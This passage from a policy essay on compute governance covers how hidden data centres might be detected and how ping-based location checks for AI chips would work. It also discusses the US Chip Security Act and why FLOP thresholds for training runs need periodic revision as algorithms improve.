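Under the higher cap, a regulator could mostly ignore sites that satellites can't recognise, but under the lower cap, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the rules within a month.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to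 hide.

Electricity records have the same weakness at small scales. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Many other customers use steady power day and night, including cold stores, telephone exchanges and 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A utility could give inspectors a list of places to check, but a state hiding a data centre would be unlikely to let its utilities cooperate.

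Other signals are even weaker. A training run's heavy traffic stays on the internal network, so eavesdropping on the site's internet connection reveals little. Seismic sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even underground, but only if someone already suspects the site and has placed sensors nearby. Informants and sales records may help more, though a small site has fewer employees and suppliers who could talk.

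The best defence is therefore to register chips before anyone can hide them. If every new chip entered the registry at the factory, states would need to search only for the chips sold before the treaty began.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A registry entry is useful only if the chip is still at the recorded location. Tavenner describes ping-based location checks, the method that has attracted the most interest. These checks measure how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and trusted "landmark" servers.

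Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. An operator can delay the answer but can't speed it up beyond this limit, so changing the timing can't make a distant chip look close. The chip must also sign its answer, or any computer in Singapore could reply in its place.

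Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared pings with GPS, video inspections, inventory software, physical inspections and other methods. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios under different assumptions. One of the researchers told Tavenner that pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

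CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would give investigators leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends using pings for routine checks, sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. An earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, also recommends combining location checks with a central registry.

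A chip in a warehouse can't respond to a ping, and a smuggler can keep a stolen chip offline. Pings would then show which chip had gone missing but not where it was. That would still be useful, because a regulator would have a list of serial numbers and last known owners instead of an estimate of how many chips were missing. The regulator would have to set a deadline for each chip to respond and treat a prolonged lack of response as a reason to investigate.

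R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues against pings on security grounds. The system would need 39 to 500 landmark servers, by CSET's estimate, and attackers could disable them by flooding them with traffic. Smugglers could also put chips where the timing can't establish which country they are in, which would be easiest near a border. The think tank worries most that the chip would sign its answers in the secure area that protects customers' data, and that connecting this area to a network would expose it to attack. CSET favours signing in firmware. Ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, and new hardware wouldn't help with chips already sold.

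A compute regulator would also learn little about a chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. The regulator would need the location check to find the meter, and the meter to measure how much work the chip had done.

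### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks for exported chips. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)).

Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms and would not have to require pings. The options include periodic audits at the customer's site and company attestations. Attestations would bring back the self-reporting that a meter is supposed to replace.

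Rehman points out that the deadlines have become longer. Exported chips would need a security mechanism within a year of the law's enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might not be required for about four years. Within a year, the department would also have to issue a rule on reporting chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, including any that show signs of tampering.

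The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

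They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The magazine said the remark went further than anything Nvidia had stated publicly. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes work on H100s. The industry's stronger argument is that nobody has tested such a system worldwide, a concern that a gradual introduction could address but a prototype can't.

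By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his approval was the last one needed to attach them. Congress had not yet released the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

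Nvidia has started to act before the law requires it to. On 30 November, the company said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The Act would be an incomplete basis for compute metering. It covers exported chips but not accelerators in American data centres, and it does not require anyone to count operations. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. A rival state would presumably want the same information about chips in the United States.

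### A threshold that needs revising

Even if every accelerator were registered and accurately metered, the total recorded compute could become a poor guide to what a model can do.

Fuel pump regulation only has to ensure that a buyer who pays for a litre of petrol gets a litre, so it doesn't matter that a litre takes a modern car further than it took an old one. But suppose a government wanted to limit driving and allowed each car 1,000 litres a year. A car that used ten litres per 100 kilometres could travel 10,000 kilometres. Once engines needed only five litres, the same ration would allow 20,000. The government would have to halve the ration to keep the original limit on driving, even though the pumps were still accurate.

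FLOP thresholds have this problem because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year (an invented rate). A cap of 7 × 10^25 FLOP that just kept the capability out of reach today would have to fall to about 9 × 10^24 within three years. Hidden sites would become more dangerous too. By then, 1,250 accelerators could do in seven months what now takes 10,000 of the same speed, and a site of that size would be well below the 10 MW limit for satellites.

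A threshold may also need to rise. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically, because frontier training runs have grown so much. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to impose extra duties on only the few most advanced models, but if the purpose is to keep a particular capability out of reach, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. A law should therefore state the purpose of its threshold so that the people who revise it know whether to raise or lower it.

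Developers also use more compute after the main training run, in post-training, where they train the model further, for example to make it better at reasoning or using software. This can add a lot of capability for comparatively little compute, so MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit for it of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a whole run. At 40% utilisation, 100 accelerators in a shipping container could reach that limit in 29 days. Another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, *A Narrow Path*, requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, without setting a FLOP limit for them. That rule would not go out of date as algorithms improve, but no meter could show when a developer had broken it.

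Using a model also takes compute, and a model can often solve harder problems when it runs for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run models as multi-step agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each operation therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a limit on operations alone would not have accounted for that gain.

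A regulator can prepare for these changes by keeping the definition of a FLOP and the design of the meter stable, and putting the thresholds in a schedule that it reviews every year. Weights and measures officials revise their rule book annually without changing the definition of a gallon. The meters should also record training runs below the current threshold, because a revision may lower it, and the regulator would then need those records to find the older models that are newly covered.

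A hard cap must be low enough to prevent dangerous runs without blocking useful work, so the regulator would also need regular evidence of how much capability a given amount of compute can produce.
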